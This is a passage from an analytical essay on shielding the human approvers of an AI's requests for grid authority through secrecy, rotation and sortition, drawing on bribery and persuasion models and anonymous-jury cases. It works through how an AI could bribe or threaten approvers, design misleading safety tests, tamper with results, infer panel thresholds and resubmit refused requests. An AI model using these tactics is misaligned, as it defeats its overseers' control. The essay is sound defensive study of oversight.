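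In the example, this requires a pool of 25. One hidden approver among 25 candidates deters bribes as effectively as five named approvers who must all agree, and takes a fifth of the work. But the model assumes approvers never make honest mistakes, so a utility that worries about mistakes will want several approvers anyway.

It can then hide all of them. For a hidden panel of known size that must be unanimous, the condition is *μₙ*/*N* ≤ *S*/*v*. With exponential corruptibility, a named panel of three deters bribes up to *μv*/*S* = 9, and a hidden panel of three drawn from a pool of 60 deters them up to 180. The grid's two-of-three rule lowers these figures to 3.6 and 72, but under either rule, hiding the panel lets it withstand 20 times as much temptation. This factor is the pool size divided by the panel size, so it drops to 4 if leaks shrink the anonymity set to 12. Since nobody knows *μ*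 for grid engineers, the factor is more useful than the absolute numbers.

### Why the AI should know how many approvers there are

Name-Correa and Yildirim find that revealing the panel's size but not its members' names is always at least as good as revealing everything or nothing, and sometimes better.

Serving on a panel takes time, so if nobody is offering bribes, the utility will be tempted to let one person decide quietly and spare the others. An AI that can't see the panel will expect this and may then find bribery worthwhile after all. Announcing the panel's size removes the problem, provided the utility keeps to it.

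In the example with *μv*/*S* = 25, announcing the number of hidden approvers matters if the pool has between 7 and 24 people. With a pool of 10, the utility can announce three hidden approvers and deter bribes completely. If it announces nothing, it sometimes uses three and sometimes two, and the AI offers some bribes. With 25 or more people in the pool, a single hidden approver is enough, so the announcement adds nothing.

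Figure skating adopted something similar after a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. A computer randomly selected seven of the 14 judges' marks to count, so everyone knew how many marks mattered but not whose. For the grid, an auditor with access to the sealed register could confirm that three people had really decided. The AI would learn how many people it has to win over, but in this model that knowledge discourages it from trying.

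### Why threats are cheaper than bribes

The AI has to pay for a bribe that works, but it spends anything on a threat only if the threat fails and the AI has to carry it out. If approvers care equally about both, the AI will prefer threats. In the model, the possibility of threats raises the stakes from *v* to *v* + *T*, where *T* is the most that the AI can spend on carrying them out. A named panel is then safe only if *μₙ*/*n* ≤ *S*/(*v* + *T*).

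If *T* is three times *v*, the named panel in the running example has to grow from five people to 10. By the same reasoning, the pool needed to protect a single hidden approver grows from 25 people to 100. The grid's pool of 60 would deter the bribes but not the threats.

Even this may be too optimistic when the threatener is an AI, because the model assumes that the threatener's cost rises in proportion to the harm it does. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published an article, which takes a language model almost no effort. If the AI can also threaten the whole pool in a single message, spreading the threat over more people doesn't raise its cost much. Secrecy would still make a personal attack harder to write, because the AI would lack information about the approver, but the model doesn't include this benefit.

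The utility can also make approvers harder to bribe by requiring them to defend their approvals. In the model, an approver who consents to a harmful request then incurs a penalty of *c* for each unit of harm, which divides the effect of a bribe by 1 + *c*. If *c* is 3, the named panel in the example can shrink from five to three. The approvers could give this defence to an auditor, so the AI needn't learn anything from it.

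Inattentive approvers have the opposite effect. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that if studying a request takes effort, only one member of the panel will do it, while the others vote yes and leave the decision to her. The named panel then needs 25 members instead of five. Even with every member named, it works only because the AI can't tell which of the 25 has studied the request.

### When the AI knows that its request is bad

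The assumption that the applicant doesn't know *s* is the one that fits an AI worst. The grid AI has run its plan through simulations and may well know about a fault the panel hasn't found. An AI that knows its request is harmful also knows that honest approvers will refuse it, so it has nothing to lose by offering a bribe that it pays only if the request is approved. Name-Correa and Yildirim note that an informed applicant always offers a bribe in this situation, so no panel size deters it completely.

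A panel can still make success less likely. Suppose the AI knows that its request is moderately harmful, with *s* halfway between zero and the worst possible value. Keeping *μ* at 25, setting *v* equal to *S*, and letting the AI choose its best bribe gives these results:

| Who decides | Share of *v* that the AI offers in total | Chance that the harmful request succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One named approver | 13% | 86% |
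| Five named approvers, all of whom must consent | 50% | 37% |
| One hidden approver from a pool of 25 | 50% | 37% |
| One hidden approver from a pool of 60 | 50% | 15% |

The five named approvers and the hidden approver among 25 were supposed to rule out bribery, but both let the harmful request through more than a third of the time. Secrecy still helps a lot, cutting the success rate from 86% to 37% or 15%. But a utility that relied on the original condition would wrongly believe it was safe.

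The rates also depend on the pool containing some very corruptible people, which the exponential distribution guarantees. If even the most corruptible person cared little about money, sufficiently harmful requests would fail no matter how much the AI could afford to offer.

### Persuading an approver whose standards are unknown

An AI can also influence approvers by controlling what they learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model. In it, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and accounts for this, but the prosecutor can still gain by choosing the right investigation.

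In the grid version, the AI chooses a safety test for its plan and reports whether the plan passed. Everyone initially gives the plan a 0.3 probability of being safe. The utility draws one approver, who consents if the test result raises this probability to at least her threshold. Her threshold is 0.5 if she thinks granting an unsafe request is as bad as refusing a safe one, and 0.9 if she thinks it is nine times as bad.

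The best test for the AI passes every safe plan and some unsafe ones. Let *q* be the share of unsafe plans that pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan is safe given that it passed is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

The AI wants *q* to be as high as possible without this probability falling below the threshold, *t*, so it sets the two equal. The denominator is the overall chance of a pass, which must therefore be 0.3/*t*. An AI that knows the threshold can do this separately for each approver:

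| Approver's threshold | Unsafe plans that pass | All requests that win consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 18.4% | 42.9% |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 33.3% |

If the three thresholds are equally likely, the AI wins consent 45.4% of the time, although only 30% of its plans are safe.

When the approver is hidden, the AI knows the three possible thresholds but not which one it faces, so it has to choose one test for all of them. The test designed for a threshold of 0.5 passes 60% of plans, but only a third of approvers accept it, so the AI wins approval 20% of the time. The test for 0.7 passes 42.9% of plans and two-thirds of approvers accept it, which raises the approval rate to 28.6%. The test for 0.9 passes only 33.3%, but every approver accepts it, so the AI does best by satisfying the strictest approver.

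A test with several grades of result would do no better. Beliefs after the test must average 0.3, so the AI has a fixed amount of belief to distribute. It gains the most consent per unit of belief by raising belief to 0.9, which wins everyone and yields 1.11 units. The other two thresholds yield 0.95 and 0.67.

The fall in the share of requests that win consent, from 45.4% to 33.3%, understates the improvement in safety because both figures include 30 percentage points of safe plans. Unsafe plans that win consent fall from 15.4% of all requests to 3.3%, a reduction of nearly four-fifths.

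The result is similar for a panel of three. Suppose the pool has 20 people at each threshold, and the panel members all read the same test report and decide by majority vote. The AI wins the vote 44.8% of the time if it knows who the members are and 33.3% of the time if it doesn't.

### When the AI gives up on the strictest approver

This protection depends on how the thresholds are spread. If they are instead 0.5, 0.55 and 0.95, again equally likely, an AI that knows which approver it faces wins 60%, 54.5% and 31.6% of the time, or 48.7% on average. An AI that doesn't know wins 20% of the time with the test for the lowest threshold, 36.4% with the test for 0.55, and 31.6% with the test for 0.95. It now does best with the test for 0.55, which satisfies every approver except the strictest.

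Secrecy still lowers the AI's success rate, from 48.7% to 36.4%, but mostly by blocking safe plans. Approved safe plans fall from 30% to 20% of all requests, because the strictest approver now refuses everything, while approved unsafe plans fall only from 18.7% to 16.4%. The strictest approver wouldn't regard her refusals as a loss, since a test designed for her threshold leaves her indifferent between consenting and refusing, but the utility might well see them as one.

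With three equally likely thresholds like these, the AI satisfies the strictest approver only if her threshold is less than one and a half times the middle one. This condition holds when the two thresholds are 0.9 and 0.7, but not when they are 0.95 and 0.55. One very cautious person in a pool of lenient ones therefore does little to restrain the AI, so a utility that wants its pool to be cautious should appoint several cautious people.

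### Could the AI simply ask?

The AI might try to recover the missing information by asking approvers how cautious they are and offering each a matching test. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, found that such a menu of tests works no better than a single test for everybody, because people choose from the menu in their own interest. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, extends this result to people who must spend effort to take in the information.

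Kolotilin and colleagues' result requires the receiver to have only two options, and it can fail with three or more. A panel that can only grant or refuse a request meets this condition, but one that can also grant part of it doesn't. It would be safer not to let the AI question a panel with that third option about its preferences.

Guessing a threshold too low is worse for the persuader than guessing too high. In Robertson (2018), *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, a prosecutor who underestimates how much a judge fears convicting an innocent person achieves nothing, because the judge ignores his evidence. If he overestimates it, he loses only some convictions. If the grid AI designs its test for a threshold of 0.5 and the real one is 0.55, it never wins consent. If it designs the test for 0.6, it wins consent 50% of the time instead of a possible 54.5%. Robertson suggests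 warning judges privately about wrongful convictions, and a utility could similarly brief its approvers on past failures without telling the AI.

So far the AI has known which thresholds exist and how common they are. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) considers a sender who knows only the average threshold and the range, and who prepares for the worst case. With a prior of 0.3 and an average threshold of 0.7, the paper's formula guarantees the AI consent only 2 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 18% of the time. The AI may do better if the actual pool is more favorable than the worst case. The gap between 18% and 33.3% suggests that it is worth hiding the overall distribution of attitudes in the pool as well as the names.

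### What an honest test is worth

The persuasion model's weakest assumption is that the AI can't falsify or conceal the test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a key assumption, and it is reasonable for a prosecutor who is legally required to disclose the result. But the grid AI may be running simulations on its own machines, and could run a hundred and report only the most favorable one.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption with a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes a message the political leader chooses. For the grid, suppose the test is perfect, but the AI sometimes replaces the result with a pass, and the approvers know how often. An approver with a threshold of 0.5 will trust a pass only if at least 57% of results are genuine. With a threshold of 0.9, she needs at least 95%.

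Approvers who know about the tampering are therefore hard to fool. If they don't know, the AI can report a pass every time and win every request, whether or not it knows who they are. Compared with that, the difference between 45.4% and 33.3% is small. Having an independent laboratory run the tests would protect the panel against this tampering, which secrecy can't prevent.

The model also assumes that approvers understand how the evidence was produced and update their beliefs correctly, which Kamenica (2019) describes as standard in this literature. Real people are less careful. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information about the listener accounted for only about a twentieth of the AI's persuasive effect, whereas in the model, not knowing the threshold reduces the AI's success by about a quarter (12.1 of 45.4 points).

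The two figures measure different things, but a likely reason for the gap is that, in the model, the AI knows the approver's threshold, the one fact that decides the matter, and not just her general profile. Her votes on earlier requests would partly reveal that threshold.

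## Rotating approvers

Rotation means changing who sits on the panel from one request to the next. An institution can have rotation without anonymity, or anonymity without rotation. If a utility let the same three unnamed engineers decide every request, the AI would gradually learn what they accept. The US court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rotates its members without hiding their names. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Chief Justice publicly designates its 11 judges, and each serves for at most seven years and can't return.

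### What a fixed panel gives away

Suppose the grid AI files 20 requests a year and three people vote on each one, making 60 individual decisions. With a fixed panel, the AI gets 20 decisions from each of three people. If the utility instead goes through its whole pool before calling anyone twice, the AI gets one decision from each of 60 people.

The AI can learn a lot from twenty decisions, even if it sees only the panel's answers. In the persuasion model, a panel that needs two of three votes will consent whenever the evidence reaches the median of its members' thresholds, so the AI can treat the panel as one person with that threshold.

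Suppose the AI knows only that this middle threshold lies between 0.5 and 1. It submits evidence that supports a confidence of 0.75, and the answer shows which half of the range contains the threshold. After four requests, the remaining range is about 0.03 wide. The AI can then design its tests for this panel almost as well as if it knew the members. In the earlier example, designing tests for the panel raised its success rate from 33.3% to 44.8%. The search would take longer in practice because approvers waver and the AI can't adjust its evidence so finely, but it has 20 requests.

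Rotation protects against this only to the extent that the AI could otherwise link decisions. If the AI couldn't tell whether any two decisions came from the same person, it would have 60 observations about approvers in general, whether or not the approvers rotated. A fixed panel is the worst case because the AI can link the panel's decisions just by knowing that the panel is fixed. Even with rotation, an AI that can recognize people by their writing style can add to its earlier observations of anyone who serves again.

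If the utility draws each panel at random from all 60 people, about 16 of them will serve at least twice in a year and about 21 won't serve at all. Having everyone serve once before anyone serves again avoids the repeats but makes later panels easier to guess, since an AI that has identified everyone who has served so far can work out the three members of the last panel. A reasonable compromise is a random draw that skips anyone who has served recently.

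### Bribing a partner who keeps changing

The most direct experimental evidence on rotation comes from a bribery game in *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), which participants, mostly students, played for 30 rounds. In each round, a "firm" could offer an "official" up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received triple that amount if she accepted. She then chose between an honest option that gave each of them 36 talers and a dishonest one that gave the firm 56 and her 30. The dishonest option also cost each of the 16 other participants three talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

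In some sessions, each firm faced the same official throughout, while in others the experimenter re-matched the players every round. Rotation cut the average bribe offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65 and led to two-thirds fewer bad decisions caused by bribery.

Nobody knew their partner's name in either version. Players in fixed pairs knew only that they were facing the same person as before, and that was enough to sustain much more bribery. Rotating players also met the same partners repeatedly, because Abbink matched them within groups of three firms and three officials, but they weren't told this and couldn't recognize each other. This is good evidence that being able to link one encounter to another matters even when names are hidden.

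How far Abbink's result applies to an AI depends on when the AI pays. Abbink's officials could take the money and still decide honestly, so a firm had to trust them. An AI might pay only after approval. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) tested officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) also found, in experiments in both countries, that officials returned favours less often to strangers.

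Rotation is usually slower outside the laboratory. The anti-corruption centre U4 describes how customs services move officials between offices at regular intervals. Between moves, an official and a firm have time to get to know each other.

### Asking again until a panel says yes

A freshly drawn panel also gives the AI a fresh chance. If the AI has swayed six of the 60 people, a random panel includes at least two of them with probability 2.4%, as calculated earlier. Suppose that the AI can resubmit a refused request to a new panel as often as it likes, and that the same six people stay swayed. It fails on any one draw with probability 0.976, so its chance of at least one success in *n* draws is

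1 − 0.976ⁿ.

With *n* = 20, this is about 39%. The AI needs only patience, and the chance rises faster if it has swayed more people:

| Draws allowed | Chance of success with 6 people swayed | With 12 people swayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 87.6% |

Resubmitting an unsafe request can work even if the AI doesn't influence any approvers. If each honest approver has an independent 10% chance of missing the request's flaw, two or more members of a three-person panel will miss it 2.8% of the time. If two approvals are enough, the request has a 43% chance of being approved by at least one of 20 fresh panels.

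The same arithmetic applies to 20 different requests. If the utility draws one hidden panel in January and keeps it all year, the AI has a 2.4% chance of controlling all 20 decisions. If the utility draws a new panel for each request, the AI has a 39% chance of controlling at least one decision. Either way, the AI controls about 0.5 decisions on average. Leaving aside what the AI learns about a fixed panel, rotation is safer if the utility could recover from one bad grant but not from 20, and more dangerous if a single bad grant would give the AI all it needs.

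American prosecutors can also ask again after a grand jury refuses to charge someone. A federal grand jury typically has 23 members, who meet in secret, and 12 of them must agree to a charge. In September 2025, a federal grand jury in Washington refused to charge Kevontae Stewart. Prosecutors then took the case to a grand jury of the city's local court, and that grand jury charged him. In *United States v. Stewart* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the court had received over 5,000 indictments since 2005 and that the government had never before tried this. The court accepted the indictment that November and later put the case on hold during an appeal, according to the docket in NACDL's *United States v. Stewart*.

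Asking again doesn't always work. Mondaq's *Grand Juries* reports that prosecutors failed to get a new indictment of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, in both Norfolk and Alexandria. Grand juries also repeatedly refused to indict Sean Dunn on a felony charge for allegedly throwing a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors then filed a lesser charge, and he was acquitted, according to Davis Vanguard's *As Grand Juries Say No, a Long-Quiet Safeguard Reemerges* (2026). An AI that is refused authority might similarly look for a smaller power that it can get without a panel.

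We can't tell from these cases how often a second attempt succeeds, partly because refusals are usually secret. CREW, a watchdog group in Washington, proposed in September 2026 that courts give notice of refusals, since a person may otherwise face repeated attempts without knowing it. For the grid, each new panel should at least learn that an earlier one refused.

### A limit on attempts, or the same panel again

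The utility could limit the number of attempts. With six people swayed, allowing three attempts instead of 20 lowers the AI's chance from 39% to 7.1%. But someone must decide which requests count as the same. The US Department of Justice treats a matter as the same if it involves the same event and the same suspect, and prosecutors need the responsible US Attorney's permission to present it again. The grid AI could reword its request or split it into 20 requests for different districts, so whoever enforces the limit needs to see them all. That person also shouldn't want the request to succeed. The Justice Department's rule doesn't meet this condition, because the US Attorney heads the office that is seeking the charge.

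Alternatively, the utility could return a repeated request to the panel that refused it. If the AI relies on the same six people, its chance stays at 2.4% however often it asks, because a panel with fewer than two of them will have the same members each time. Honest errors also become less dangerous, since approvers who found a flaw once will probably check for it again.

The AI could respond by trying to sway a different six people before each attempt. After ten attempts it would have approached all 60 people in the pool, with a 24.3% chance that one of its groups had included two of the panel's members. If each attempt had gone to a fresh panel, the AI would have had a 21.8% chance using only the original six, so returning the request to the same panel doesn't lower its chance of reaching two members. Returning the request works mainly because it forces the AI to approach more people, any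 of whom might report it. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that everyone stays silent is 53% for the original six and about 0.2% for all 60.

Sending repeated requests to the same panel has two drawbacks. The AI can use the repeated answers to search for the panel's threshold, so the utility would still need to limit requests. And a panel that wrongly refused a sound request will probably refuse it again. The surveillance court has a rule for this second problem. Once one of its judges denies an application, no other judge may hear it alone. The judge who denied it must write down every reason, and the government can ask a separate court of three judges to review the sealed record. A utility could similarly allow one revised attempt before the same panel, followed by an appeal to people who can read the first panel's reasons. That would correct some honest errors without letting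 the AI try 20 different panels.

### Less experience, more people with a secret

Under full rotation, an approver decides one request a year, while the AI takes part in all 20. She may not notice that a request looks modest only because earlier panels granted most of what the AI wanted. The utility could keep a file of past requests and reasons that approvers can read but the AI can't. It could also keep a permanent adviser with no vote, much as the surveillance court keeps a list of at least five outside experts. But the adviser would become a valuable target.

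The need for expertise also limits how much the utility can rotate approvers. If every panel needs one of the six people who understand protective relays, each of them will serve three or four times a year, and the AI will have more decisions from each person to link together. Training more specialists would help, but Abbink lists training, time to settle into a new job and higher salaries for more broadly qualified staff among the costs of rotation.

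Rotation also means more people have to keep the secret. If each person who serves has a 1% chance of leaking during the year, a fixed panel of three has a 3% chance of a leak, and a rotating group of 60 has a 45% chance. But a leak from the fixed panel exposes all 20 decisions, while a leak from a rotating panel exposes only one, so the expected number of exposed decisions is about 0.6 in both cases.

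### Committees that nobody can list in advance

Cryptographers have developed a stricter form of rotation for computer networks. *Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, describes a cryptocurrency whose users must agree on which payments to record next. A different committee votes at each step. A user's computer finds out whether it is on the committee by combining its secret key with public data in a function that produces an unpredictable result. This private lottery is called *sortition*. A winner sends its vote with a proof that it won, which anyone can check.

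Until the votes go out, there is no list of committee members for an attacker to steal. Voting reveals who a member is, but by then that member has finished its work, and a new committee handles the next step.

The protocol assumes a strong adversary, which can instantly corrupt any user it chooses and may control the whole network for a time. But it also assumes that honest users hold more than two-thirds of the currency. The lottery weights users by the money they hold, so nobody gains by opening thousands of accounts. Under these assumptions, Gilad and colleagues prove that honest users will almost certainly agree on the same payments.

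Much of this confidence comes from the size of the committees. If honest users hold 80% of the money, a committee of about 2,000 has a five-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous makeup. A panel of three drawn from a pool in which 80% of people are honest fails about one time in ten. The protocol still has a version of the resubmission problem. Every extra step gives the adversary another small chance of a favourable committee, so the protocol stops after a fixed number of steps.

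Larger panels would help, though a utility can't have panels of 2,000. With seven approvers, four of whom must consent, an AI that has swayed six people has a 0.1% chance of approval per draw and a 2% chance over 20 draws. If it sways 12, the chance over 20 draws is back to 39%.

*YOSO* ("You Only Speak Once"), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, applies the same idea to computing with private data. Each participant has a role in which it sends a single message, and then the role ends. The adversary attacks any machine whose messages show it to be important, but it can't tell which machines will hold later roles, so its attacks hit those roles at random. As long as it corrupts fewer than half of the roles, the participants can compute any function of their private inputs, and the adversary can't stop them from getting the result.

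This proof assumes that something assigns the roles secretly. In one method that Gentry and colleagues discuss, a randomly chosen machine secretly selects the machine for each role, so the role is compromised if either machine is corrupt. If 10% of machines are corrupt, 19% of roles are compromised. A utility whose office draws every panel depends even more on whoever does the selecting.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to people

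A utility could use some of this technology. If approvers' own devices ran the lottery, the office wouldn't need to keep a list of panel members, which the AI might find. The grid's machinery could also use the proof of selection to verify that a real panel had answered, although the utility would need a version of the proof that doesn't reveal which member sent it.

The mathematical guarantees are harder to transfer to human approvers. Algorand's committee members need only their keys, so any of them can replace any other, which isn't true of relay specialists. Approvers also have to ask questions and discuss the answers, which takes more than one message each. Even with good notes, an engineer can't pass on her understanding of a fault as completely as a machine can pass on its data by dividing it among the members of a later committee.

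An approver also remains worth attacking after she has voted. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* points out that an attacker gains nothing by targeting a machine that has already sent its message, but an AI that publicly attacks an approver for refusing may gain a lot, because the next approver will see what happened. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) notes that some protocols of this kind require machines to erase their memory. An approver can't do that, and she can still be pressed months later to say how her colleagues voted. If she has to answer for her decision, somebody must keep a sealed register of who served, which brings back the list that the lottery avoided.

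The YOSO guarantee also covers only the machines that compute a result. The adversary may know and corrupt any number of the machines that supply the inputs, which in a panel vote are the approvers' judgments. The protocol could count three votes secretly and correctly even if the AI had persuaded all three approvers to vote yes.

Both protocols assume that the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of the participants. This is plausible when the adversary has to break into machines or buy up currency. But an argument that works on nearly everyone could sway most of the pool at once, and then almost any panel the utility drew would approve the request.

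## Anonymous juries and anonymous judges

American courts have hidden jurors' names from dangerous defendants since 1977. Their experience bears on premise 4, which is that the benefits of hiding approvers outweigh the losses in quality and accountability. Like approvers, jurors are drawn at random, and someone may badly want to influence them. But most jurors aren't experts, and the person they judge has rights that an AI asking for more authority lacks.

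### The trial of Leroy Barnes

Leroy "Nicky" Barnes ran Harlem's largest heroin network at the time. Before his trial in New York, an anonymous caller threatened to kill a government witness, and another potential witness was reportedly murdered, according to Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*. Although nobody had threatened the jurors, the judge gave each of the 150 potential jurors a number and withheld their names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds from both the prosecution and the defence.

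The judge still questioned the potential jurors at length. *United States of America v. Leroy Barnes* (1979), the Second Circuit decision that upheld his procedure, lists what he asked. Each potential juror had to give their county, family situation, occupation, education and club memberships, and describe their attitude to black people, since 14 of the 15 defendants were black. The judge also named the people and places in the case, including the doorman of a social club, and asked whether anyone knew them. After the selection, one juror reported that a black man had mugged him the previous night and that he could no longer be fair. The judge replaced him without either side needing to know his name.

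The jury convicted Barnes and ten others and acquitted two defendants. On appeal, the Second Circuit rejected the defence's argument that jurors must take public responsibility for their decisions. If anonymity made a juror feel less pressure, the court wrote, "this is as it should be", because someone who fears for his family can't judge freely. The same reasoning would support anonymity for an engineer who has to refuse an AI.

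Anonymity didn't fully protect the Barnes jury. Mangat cites an account in which Barnes and a co-defendant tried to bribe a juror they knew, and partly botched the attempt. Withholding jurors' names does little when the defendant recognizes one of them by sight. Approvers who only read written requests couldn't be recognized this way.

### How much courts hide

Every federal circuit has now used anonymous juries, and when Mangat wrote, the Supreme Court had never ruled on them. Most circuits set two conditions. The judge must have a strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection, and must take reasonable precautions to limit the harm to the defendant. On the first condition, judges consider whether the defendant:

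- is involved in organized crime;
- belongs to a group that could harm jurors;
- has tried to interfere with a court before;
- faces a long sentence or heavy fines;
- has attracted enough publicity to expose jurors to harassment.

Trial judges have a lot of freedom in applying these factors. In 2000, former Louisiana governor Edwin Edwards faced an anonymous jury although the case involved neither organized crime nor physical danger to jurors. The judge was partly worried about reporters, who had tracked down jurors in an earlier, related trial. But in 1996 an appeals court ruled that a trial judge was wrong to hide jurors' identities from a police officer who had no record of interfering with courts and whose case had drawn little publicity. New York law is stricter and lets judges withhold jurors' addresses but not their names. In 2017 a state appeals court ordered a new trial for four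 alleged gang members for that reason.

"Anonymous jury" can therefore mean several things. The cases that Mangat collects differ in four ways:

| Choice | Least secret version | Most secret version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the court hides | Names only | Names, addresses and employers, and the names and employers of spouses |
| From whom | The public | The public, the defence and the prosecution |
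| For how long | Seven days after the verdict | Indefinitely |
| What it releases later | Surnames, counties and types of job | Nothing |

In a Nebraska case, the defendant's lawyers knew the jurors' names but couldn't tell him. A utility could copy this by letting a human who represents the AI's side see the approvers' names and object to a biased approver. This would work only if the AI couldn't read that person's mail.

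### What the judge tells the jury

Jurors identified by number instead of name will wonder why. If they conclude that the defendant is dangerous, they may no longer presume him innocent. Judges therefore usually tell jurors that the reason is press attention. Mangat reproduces a typical instruction, in which the judge says that the case may attract publicity, that curious people may pry into jurors' lives, and that using numbers will keep those people away.

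The judge in Nicodemo Scarfo's trial told jurors that anonymity guarded them against outsiders who might "muddy up the waters", according to the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Nicodemo Scarfo* (1988). He said he had adopted it to relieve their anxiety and that there was "never the slightest reality" to any feeling of insecurity. Other judges have called anonymity a common practice, a claim one appeals judge described as "a little white lie".

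### The case for making anonymity routine

King (1996), in *Nameless Justice*, proposes that courts identify jurors by number in every criminal case, at least in cities, so that anonymity would imply nothing about a particular defendant. A defence lawyer who was challenging his client's anonymous jury accepted this point, saying that passengers don't suspect a flight of being dangerous when every flight has a metal detector.

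King expects anonymity to make more people willing to serve, to make jurors answer questions about themselves more honestly, and to improve deliberation by making jurors less afraid. Her evidence is suggestive but limited. When two California judges let jurors choose, only six or seven of 2,800 in one courthouse wanted their names made public. In a magazine survey of 1,059 readers, 84% said that jurors in all criminal cases should be allowed to serve anonymously, but people who answer magazine surveys aren't a random sample. Researchers who interviewed 190 former jurors found that about a quarter hadn't disclosed during selection that they or a relative had been a victim of crime. Embarrassment may partly explain their silence, but nobody tested whether they would have been more candid if they had been identified by number instead of name.

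Anonymity also doesn't remove fear completely. After the 1993 trial of police officers accused of killing Malice Green, a motorist, seven of 26 jurors said they had worried about their safety even though the court had kept their identities secret.

The main objection to King's proposal is that people take less care when nobody can hold them to account. Mangat argues that anonymity makes jurors less aware of themselves as individuals, so they put in less effort and go along with the majority more easily. King replies that jurors still have to defend their views to one another. She also reviews experiments on accountability, which had mixed results. In one, students judged a hypothetical defendant, and those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgment recalled more detail and were more willing to revise their first impression than those who found out afterwards or never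 had to. But other experiments found that accountable people pass responsibility to someone else, give too much weight to the worst case and move towards what they think their audience wants.

These findings suggest that approvers should be accountable to someone other than the AI or the public. Before approvers read a request, the utility could tell them that they will have to explain their decision to an auditor. The auditor should not reveal her own opinion, because people tend to shift towards the views of their audience.

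### Fifteen percent more guilty verdicts

The best-known evidence that anonymity changes verdicts is a mock-jury experiment that Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham published in 1998. Mangat reports that anonymous jurors returned about 15% more guilty verdicts than jurors who weren't anonymous. Some of the anonymous jurors were told that identifying them by number would protect them from outside harassment, and others were told it was for their safety. Neither explanation significantly affected the verdicts.

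Mangat doesn't give the number of juries or their conviction rates, so the 15% could be an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If identified juries had convicted half the time, anonymous juries would have convicted 65% of the time on the first reading and 57.5% on the second. Either increase would matter a great deal to a defendant. But a higher conviction rate doesn't by itself show that anonymous juries decided worse, since some of the extra convictions may have been correct.

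It is also unclear why anonymity would raise convictions. Real jurors might convict more readily because they no longer fear revenge, but mock jurors faced no such risk. The mock jurors might have inferred that the defendant was dangerous. If so, those told that anonymity was for their safety should have convicted more often, but the experiment found no significant difference. A small experiment could easily miss one. This gives some support to the idea that anonymous people are more willing to punish, or less careful, but I have little confidence in that inference because it rests on one experiment.

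### More refusals, or less care?

The same shift could affect approvers in either direction. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 20% of sound requests and misses the flaw in 10% of unsound ones. A panel that needs two of three votes then refuses 10.4% of sound requests and grants 2.8% of unsound ones. If anonymity made each approver 15 percentage points more likely to refuse a sound request, the panel would refuse 28.2% of them. That would be annoying and sometimes harmful, but the AI could be given the authority later. If anonymity instead made each approver 15 points more likely to miss a flaw, the panel would grant 15.6% of unsound requests, more than five times the original rate.

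We can't predict from the mock-jury result whether hiding approvers' names would lead to more refusals or more approvals. Refusing a request is harsh on the AI, as a guilty verdict is harsh on a defendant, but it is also the safe choice for an engineer who fears blame for a blackout. Hiding her name might therefore make her more willing to consent. The utility could find out by slipping test requests with known flaws into the queue and comparing the decisions of named and anonymous panels.

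### The juror who approached the defendant

Anonymity can also hide a corrupt juror from people who would have caught him. *Secret Justice* (Gauthier, 2000), a report for the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a trial of the mobster John Gotti in which the judge withheld jurors' names to prevent tampering. One juror, George Pape, had ties to another organized crime group. He contacted Gotti's side, took a bribe and arranged an acquittal.

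Secrecy forces the AI to guess who is on the panel, but an approver who wants money can spare it the guesswork.

As Gauthier argues, prosecutors or reporters could have investigated Pape if they had known his name, but nobody knows whether they would have found the connection in time. She also suggests that openness may have helped convict Al Capone and Lucky Luciano, but two convictions without anonymous juries are little evidence of how often bribery succeeds. In *Anonymous Juries*, Abramovsky and Edelstein would allow anonymity only in exigent circumstances.

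The lesson for the grid is to investigate everyone in the pool before the draw. Somebody at the utility should know about an approver's debts and outside interests, even if the AI doesn't know she is an approver.

### Sixty engineers are a small town

King limits her proposal to places where anonymity is feasible. In a small community, she writes, a glimpse of a face or a few details about someone's job could identify a juror. Gauthier reports that during one of the Edwards trials, people recognized a juror who was a prominent local professor.

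Published details can do the same in a big city. At Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York in April 2024, the court kept jurors' names from the public, but news reports described some of their answers during selection. One woman asked to leave the jury after friends, relatives and colleagues asked whether she was on it. The judge excused her and told reporters not to publish jurors' employers.

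People can also identify anonymous jurors by following them. The jurors who tried members of the Branch Davidians, a Texas religious sect, were promised anonymity. King reports that a supporter of an advocacy group followed them to a secret parking lot and copied their license plates. The group, which tells jurors they may acquit even when the law calls for conviction, then mailed each of them a pamphlet.

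A pool of 60 engineers at one utility is more like a small town's jury pool than New York's. Colleagues know who understands relays and who was away from their desk on Tuesday, so they may be able to guess who the approvers are. If they discuss this in messages the AI can read, sealing the official list won't help much.

### Judges without faces

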